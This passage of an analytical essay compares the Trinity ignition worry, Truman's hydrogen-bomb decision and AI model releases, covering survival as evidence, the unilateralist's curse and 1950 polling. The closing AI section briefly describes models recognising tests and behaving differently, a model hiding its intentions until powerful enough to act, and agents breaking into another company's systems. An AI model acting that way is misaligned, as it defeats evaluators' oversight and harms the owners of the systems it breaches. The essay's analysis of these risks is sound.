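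| Rival feared | Germany, which had surrendered by the time of the test | The Soviet Union | Other AI developers, and attackers with similar tools |

Only the ignition case clearly has all three features of a small-group existential decision: few deciders, stakes for everyone and no outside scrutiny. Truman's decision endangered humanity less directly, and some of his advisers strongly opposed the bomb. Astra is the weakest match, because a model that can break into well-defended networks could do severe harm, but far short of ending humanity. Its release matters here mainly because it was one of a series, and the same few companies expect to make the same kind of decision about much stronger models.

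### Survival as evidence

The atmosphere did not ignite in July 1945, and no country has used a hydrogen bomb in a war. These outcomes alone do not show that the people who made the decisions judged well.

Suppose that before Trinity someone thought two possibilities equally likely: that a nuclear explosion could never ignite the air, or that every explosion had a 10 percent chance of doing so. One safe test should raise their confidence that ignition was impossible only from 50 percent to about 53 percent, because a safe test was likely either way. Twenty safe tests should raise it to about 89 percent.

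Even that may be too generous. If physicists on a thousand planets each carried out a test with a 90 percent chance of igniting the air, about 900 planets would burn. Historians on the other hundred would record that the physicists were right. Only survivors can look back at such a test, so they will always find that their world survived it, however dangerous it was. On this reasoning, surviving twenty tests is no better evidence of safety than surviving one, and the person who started at 50 percent should stay there.

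Philosophers disagree about how much we can infer from our own survival. In an example by John Leslie, a prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and finds that all of them have missed. The prisoner could not have observed anything else, but still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. If Leslie is right, our survival is some evidence that the risk was low, though surviving a single test is only weak evidence.

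Better evidence is available without settling this argument. The Oak Ridge physicists who measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse would have lived to report a dangerously high figure, so the low one they found is real evidence of safety. Castle Bravo is useful for the same reason, because it was a serious mistake that witnesses survived, and we can learn from it how such forecasts go wrong.

The hydrogen bomb differs from atmospheric ignition because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors to record it. The absence of such a war is therefore better evidence of safety than the absence of atmospheric ignition, but it is still not strong evidence. If the chance of a war with hydrogen bombs had been 1 percent every year since the first big test in 1952, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been about 48 percent. Avoiding war for that long would not be surprising even if Truman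 and Stalin had left the world in considerable danger.

A good outcome is also weak evidence that a decision was sound at the time. Bethe had physical reasons for thinking the air would not burn. If he had simply guessed, the air still would not have burned, but relying on his guess would have been reckless.

### When any one of several can act

Suppose that five laboratories can each release something that would do more harm than good, and that each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding to release it. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 percent, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 41 percent. With ten laboratories, that chance rises to about 65 percent.

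The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even when no one is selfish or careless, because the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic. The more people who can act alone, the more optimistic that person is likely to be.

The attempt to keep the chain reaction secret in 1939 is an example. Ord writes that once physicists knew about fission, Fermi, Oppenheimer and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris all independently thought of a chain reaction within about a week. Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie on 2 February asking him not to publish. In New York, Fermi gave way to his colleagues who wanted secrecy, but Joliot-Curie's team published in *Nature* in March and again in April. A week after the second article, the Germans held a secret meeting on fission. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989), a study of public opinion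 and arms control, reports that almost 100 related articles had appeared by the end of the year.

The curse explains much less about the hydrogen bomb. If two governments each had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly building it, the chance that at least one would do so would be only 19 percent. But the decisions were not independent, because each government had reason to build the bomb in case the other did, so the real chance was surely far higher. The curse also assumes that everyone wants roughly the same thing and differs only in judgement, which was not true of Truman and Stalin. Rivals like these can each build a weapon that both would prefer did not exist, even if neither makes a mistake. An agreement might have solved that problem, but Bundy points out in The New York Review of Books that neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative.

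AI companies fall between the physicists of 1939 and the two governments. They say they want much the same thing, safe and useful AI, but they differ over how much risk a given model carries. They also compete for customers, so a release by one puts pressure on the rest. Their judgements are not independent, because they read the same research and hire one another's staff. If all five laboratories in the example always made the same mistakes, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 41 percent to 10 percent, but no company could notice another's mistake.

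The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If any one of five reviewers can block a release that would do more good than harm, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of objecting, the release has a 41 percent chance of being blocked. Adding reviewers raises that chance, just as adding people who can each act alone raises the chance that someone acts.

### What the public thought in 1950

The clearest polling figures from the period give only limited support to the idea that the public would have been more cautious about the hydrogen bomb than Truman was. They concern atomic bombs and international control. The figures up to June 1950 come from Graham's collection, and the last two from Gallup.

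| Date | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| October 1945 | How should the United States have used the atomic bomb against Japan? | As it did, 54%; many more bombs, quickly, before Japan could surrender, 23%; not at all, 5% |
| October 1949 | Would you favour international control if every country had to stop making atomic bombs? | Yes, 68%; no, 22% |
| October 1949 | Can we count on Russia to meet us halfway? | Yes, 19%; no, 69% |
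| March 1950 | Should the government do more to reach an agreement with Russia on the atomic bomb? | Yes, 25% |
| June 1950 | Should all countries agree to international control now? | Yes, 58%; no, 31% |
| August 1950 | Should the United States use the atomic bomb in Korea? | Yes, 28%; no, 60% |
| 1951 | Should it drop an atomic bomb first in an all-out war with Russia? | Yes, 67%; only if attacked with one, 20% |

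Most Americans wanted international control of atomic energy, and most did not trust the Soviet Union to cooperate. Truman's advisers held almost exactly the same views. They went ahead with the bomb, and voters would probably have approved that decision in a referendum in early 1950. The Federation of American Scientists' *The H-Bomb Crisis* (1950), a newsletter published two weeks after Truman's announcement, found agreement "with few exceptions" that the country had to try to build the bomb. The federation was critical of government policy, so it had no reason to exaggerate the agreement.

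The twelve physicists who asked the government to promise never to use the hydrogen bomb first would have had trouble winning a public vote. In 1951 Gallup found more than three times as much support for striking first with an atomic bomb as for waiting. But most people opposed using the atomic bomb in Korea, so the public was not simply more warlike than the scientists.

Wider participation might still have changed the options. In the two weeks after the announcement, people outside the government's closed discussions proposed several things that Truman's committee had not recommended. Senator Millard Tydings wanted a world conference to achieve complete disarmament within four years. McMahon, who had pressed hard for the bomb, now asked the country to put $50 billion over five years into a United Nations fund for peaceful development, some of it in Russia. The Federation of American Scientists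 called for a new commission to review atomic policy from the beginning. The Nation's *January 31, 1950* reports that the magazine's editors opposed the bomb because protecting it would require a vast security apparatus and repressive measures at home, a reason that does not appear in the GAC's report.

The federation described no proposal to ban hydrogen bomb tests. The public did no better than Truman's advisers at finding this option, which Bundy later thought the most promising. But the public had only two weeks, and Fermi and Rabi's suggestion that other countries could detect a test was still secret.

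The government did not want the discussion to continue. Acheson told reporters on 8 February that he would not know where to find qualified commission members who were not already working on the subject for the government. Anyone who wants outside review of a secret technology faces this problem, although it was less serious for diplomacy and morality than for physics. On 9 February Truman rejected both a commission and a new approach to the Soviet Union, and said there was no use getting "all steamed up". The federation reported that the discussion had slackened by the end of the week.

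On 31 January the Society for Social Responsibility in Science sent Truman a telegram urging him not to decide until the public had thoroughly discussed the consequences. The group was small and the telegram made no difference, but it was at least one exception to Bundy's statement that there was "no audible complaint" about how Truman had decided.

Public opinion had made a difference five years earlier. Before Hiroshima, the physicist Niels Bohr, Szilard and Stimson tried privately to get the government to plan for international control of atomic energy, and failed. Afterwards, at least 70 percent of Americans supported negotiations, and Truman began them against the advice of most of his cabinet. Graham thinks public opinion was an important reason. Britain was also pressing Truman to negotiate, so it is hard to say how much public opinion contributed.

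The negotiations are less encouraging, because they show that an official who controls the information and the timing can consult the public without giving it much influence. Bernard Baruch, the financier who led the American side, followed the polls closely and used them to defend a position he had no intention of changing. By autumn 1946 he did not expect an agreement, but he told a colleague that they had to continue "until the public generally come to the opinion we have".

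### The case for leaving it to a few

The best argument for letting a small group decide is that public discussion can itself be dangerous. Joliot-Curie's articles helped every government that might want a bomb, including Germany's. The physicists who protested against the hydrogen bomb in February 1950 similarly complained that indiscretion had given the Soviet Union "the most valuable hint" by revealing that American experts thought the weapon possible. They did not know that Soviet scientists had been working on it since 1948.

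A small group may also be wiser than the majority. No vote could have settled whether nitrogen would burn. The eight GAC members who met in October 1949 thought harder about killing civilians than much of the public seems to have done in October 1945, when almost a quarter of Americans wished their country had dropped many more atomic bombs before Japan could surrender. Restricting a very dangerous technology to a few people also reduces the number who might release it by mistake.

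But small groups that work in secret also miss things, including technical mistakes. For two years the American project assumed that a uranium bomb would use slow neutrons. Such a bomb would fizzle, because the heat of the reaction would drive the uranium apart before much of it had split. The British had worked this out and sent the Americans a report, but Lyman Briggs, who ran the American committee, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Ord recounts that Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British project, had to fly to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. This mistake delayed a bomb. A similar mistake about safety could have gone unnoticed in the same way, and no British team was checking whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

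The argument from secrecy also applies to fewer questions than the people who relied on it supposed. People could discuss whether the United States should offer a test ban, or whether it should be willing to use a weapon of unlimited power on cities, without knowing how to ignite deuterium.

Urgency is a stronger argument for the physicists of 1942 than for anyone later. They believed they were racing Germany, and stopping to consult others might have lost them the war. Germany surrendered two months before the Trinity test. Delaying the test a few weeks for an independent check would still have done harm while the war with Japan continued, but it would no longer have risked a Nazi bomb.

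### How far AI resembles either case

The physicists who worried about the atmosphere could name the reaction they feared and calculate a limit on it. Nobody can do a similar calculation for whether people will lose control of an AI system, so companies have to generalise from tests. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, whereas measuring nitrogen does not change how it behaves. The fallout forecast for Castle Bravo is a closer comparison to AI than the ignition calculation, because the Bravo planners also generalised from an earlier, different test.

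AI is easier to study than atmospheric ignition in one respect, because AI systems can fail in small ways first, while the air would either have burned or not. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company could pause, investigate and design a new test. People survive such incidents and can study them, so they are better evidence than the mere fact that no catastrophe has happened. But these incidents help only if small failures come before large ones and resemble them. A model that hid its intentions until it was powerful enough to act on them might give no warning.

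The hydrogen bomb differs from AI first in its benefits. The Super was a weapon with one customer, and by not building it the United States would have given up a military advantage that even the Joint Chiefs found hard to describe. AI companies sell a product that people use for ordinary work, including the defence of their own networks, and those people are worse off if the companies withhold it. Someone who accepts the GAC majority's case against the Super could therefore reasonably support the release of Astra.

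Customers can keep using the existing models while a company tests the next one, so the benefits of AI in general are not a strong argument for releasing a particular model in a particular week. By waiting, customers lose only what the new model would have added in the meantime, which may be a lot for someone whose network is under attack and little for most other people.

Control of AI is also more widely spread. Truman could have stopped the American hydrogen bomb with one order, while a company that holds back a model stops only its own. Ord expected new technologies to involve more companies, and perhaps open academic projects, instead of competing national programmes. This makes the unilateralist's curse more relevant to AI than it was to the hydrogen bomb. An agreement on AI would probably also be harder to check than a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. Training a model takes large data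 centres, which are hard to hide, but nobody can tell from the outside what is running in them.

Governments would not necessarily make these decisions more cautiously. In the dispute over Claude, Anthropic asked for limits on military use and the government refused them. If governments came to treat the most capable models mainly as weapons, the decisions would be much more like Truman's, with the same reasons for secrecy and the same fear of a rival.

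Finally, AI companies decide repeatedly. A small risk taken at every release adds up, but repetition also lets people correct mistakes. If the Trinity test had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would have survived to learn from it. The UK AI Security Institute published its findings on Astra's cyber abilities three months too late to affect that release, but OpenAI and its critics can use them when they argue about the next model.
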